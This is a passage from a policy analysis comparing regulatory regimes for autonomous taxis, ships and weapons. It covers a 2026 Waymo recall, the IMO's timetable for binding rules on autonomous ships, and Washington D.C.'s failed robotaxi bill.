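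In the United States, no federal official would have to examine the software before launch if the taxi had ordinary controls. The 50,000 test miles that California requires with a safety driver would have only about a 10% chance of including a closure of the kind the taxi wrongly enters. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, so a company that didn't volunteer the problem might not have to report it until someone was injured, after about 50 entries. A company that acted on the first complaint could prevent further entries after about four.

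| Package | First good chance to catch the fault | If that fails, what reveals it | Closed roads entered before action | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Review before approval | A complaint, then the developer's report | 0, or about 20 | The developer if caught early, otherwise also road workers |
| Britain, once its system is working | Review before authorisation | A traffic infraction | 0, or about 12 | The developer, with taxpayers funding the investigation |
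| United States | The developer's own review | A crash report | About 4, or about 50 | The developer if it acts early, otherwise mainly road workers |

The numbers depend on invented delays, so they are weak evidence of which package is best overall, but they show that the American result depends most on how the company behaves.

A similar fault occurred in 2026, and the company handled it fairly well. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six incidents in Phoenix, where Waymo taxis failed to recognise signs closing motorway ramps, and seven near San Francisco. The incidents began in early April. One passenger told CBS that his taxi sped through a work zone while police chased it. Waymo restricted motorway driving in May and told regulators, then recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to Geo News' *Google's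 self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

Waymo's voluntary restriction on motorway driving protected people before the recall did. Waymo has a large business to protect and can afford to lose some motorway fares for a few weeks. A smaller developer might have kept its taxis on the motorway while it looked for the cause of the problem.

NHTSA could easily require companies to report when their vehicles enter closed roads. Under the federal strategy, a traffic violation may already be evidence of a safety defect, but the agency can use that evidence only if it learns of the violation. Australia's Commission removed "near-misses" from its criteria because they are subjective, but entering a closed road is much easier to define.

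Sharing real-time data on emergency closures and changed road layouts would also help, and the strategy describes work to do this. It also states that automated vehicles must work safely with existing infrastructure. This is right, because a crew that closes a lane after a crash may not update a database first.

### A voluntary code for ships, with a date for making it binding

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has planned its move from voluntary to binding rules. In May 2026, it adopted a voluntary code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* explains that the code asks for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship but leaves open much of how to achieve it. The code covers areas including risk assessment, remote operations centres,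 and search and rescue. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when ashore.

The code is voluntary, but the ships still have to comply with existing treaties such as the Safety of Life at Sea Convention. IMO scheduled talks for December 2026 on an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will learn from using the code. It plans to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

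Starting with a voluntary code and making it mandatory later suits a technology that few ships use, because officials can correct the code before everyone has to follow it. It also gives owners a reason to take the voluntary version seriously, since they know roughly what will be required. NHTSA's 2017 guidance had no timetable for becoming mandatory.

Experience from the trial period will be useful only if operators report their failures. Owners who volunteer may be more careful than average, so a good record during the trial could make the code look better than it is. Governments could reduce this bias by requiring incident reports in every trial. They also have legal questions to settle. Schuler (2026) writes in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* that IMO's earlier review left open the master's legal role, the responsibilities of remote operators and liability for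 a system's decisions. Keeping the master responsible only partly answers these questions, because a master ashore may depend on a data link that has failed.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Regulators of autonomous taxis and ships try to prevent accidental harm. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, and some of the harm they cause is intended. A safety case could show that such a weapon rarely hits the wrong target, but it can't settle whether a machine should choose human targets at all. Many governments and campaigners therefore want to ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

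The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it proposed limits that resemble an operational design domain. Forces could use them only against certain military objects, for a limited time and in a limited area, away from civilians. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

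A ban on autonomous weapons is hard to verify. A software update could allow a drone that needed a person's approval for each attack to attack on its own, and an inspector who examined only its hardware would see no difference. There is also no authority that can recall an army's weapons the way a vehicle regulator can recall cars.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that called for more talks on autonomous weapons. A separate group of government experts, working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block it, and even if it agreed on those elements, governments would still have to negotiate a treaty. In the meantime, limits on these weapons depend mainly on general humanitarian law and each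 country's own policy.

### The main trade-offs

The table compares the civilian packages.

| | EU approval | British authorisation and duties | American self-certification and permits | IMO ships code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow at first, then quick to extend to other countries | Pilots now, full system planned for 2027 | Quick federally, uneven between states | Usable now, mandatory from 2032 |
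| Cost | Mostly before sale | Before sale and throughout use | Low before sale, possibly very high after a recall or lawsuit | Falls on owners who volunteer |
| Flexibility | Open on methods, but important updates need approval | Broad standard that ministers can interpret strictly or loosely | High for software, low for vehicles without controls | High, because the code sets goals |
| Accountability | Manufacturer and approving authority | One named company for each vehicle's driving | Divided among manufacturers, agencies and courts | The master, even if ashore |
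| Regulator capacity | High, but countries can rely on each other's reviews | High in one national system | Low before a federal launch, high for investigations | High in each country that approves ships |
| Small-firm entry | Difficult, but one approval opens many markets | Difficult, because the firm must show it has enough money | Easy federally, difficult in strict states | Possible through trials, but costly to equip |

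The mix of measures that suits a small developer best may be the worst for the public. Self-certification lets a company with 20 delivery robots start quickly, but such a company also has the shortest safety record and the least money to compensate people if it is wrong. A regulator could instead allow a small fleet after a fairly brief review, require insurance and reports of every violation, and demand measured results as the fleet grows. This would apply Coglianese and Lazer's distinction over time, relying on plans while there is little data and on outcomes once there is enough.

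### Washington's rejected robotaxi bill

Factors other than safety also shape these combinations of regulation and voluntary measures. In November 2026, a District of Columbia council committee rejected a bill that Councilmember Charles Allen had introduced in May to allow driverless taxis in Washington.

The bill contained ordinary safety measures. Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026) lists 250,000 miles of testing, $5 million of insurance and an initial limit of 200 vehicles. For purposes other than safety, companies would also have had to offer similar waiting times in richer and poorer neighbourhoods and discounts for trips to Metro stations, according to Fox 5 DC's *DC bill would allow self-driving rideshare vehicles like Waymo*. A tax of 15 cents a mile would have helped pay for public transport and support for human drivers.

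The fees would have favoured large companies for reasons unrelated to safety. The original bill would have charged $1 million for an application and $5 million for a three-year permit, according to Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns*. If each taxi drove 50,000 miles a year, a company with 200 taxis would have paid 20 cents a mile in fees, or 35 cents with the tax. A company with 20 taxis would have paid $2.15 a mile with the tax.

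Labour unions still opposed the bill. At the July hearing, Teamsters Local 639 objected that the bill's protections did nothing for workers (*DC TEAMSTERS, LABOR COALITION DEMAND CITY COUNCIL REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL*, 2026). Allen then rewrote it. In a critical opinion piece, *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, Ibrahim says the new version gave Uber and Lyft drivers collective bargaining rights, let workers who maintain driverless cars form unions, and limited the city to 800 driverless vehicles. The committee split three to three, so the bill failed.

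Ibrahim blames concern about jobs, and one opponent, Zachary Parker, said he worried about existing workers. Safety also mattered. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George said the technology was still in a test phase and that the city "cannot be a guinea pig". According to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, opponents also wanted more work on motorcades, protests and pedestrians. These are reasonable questions about Washington's streets, but the council could have dealt with them by excluding certain areas or times.

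Rejecting the bill may lead to more crashes than passing it. If 800 taxis replaced 40 million miles of human driving a year, and the crash rates in the IIHS study applied to Washington, there would be about 110 fewer police-reportable crashes a year. This estimate is rough because taxis don't replace human driving mile for mile and the study didn't include Washington.

A council is entitled to weigh jobs, fair service and public transport against fewer crashes, but when one permit covers all of them, it is hard to tell which conditions make the taxis safer. Allen had a good reason to combine them. He said Washington had let Uber and Lyft in without any rules, and a city has most influence over a company before it starts operating there. However, a councilmember who was satisfied about safety but not about union jobs then had a reason to vote against the bill.
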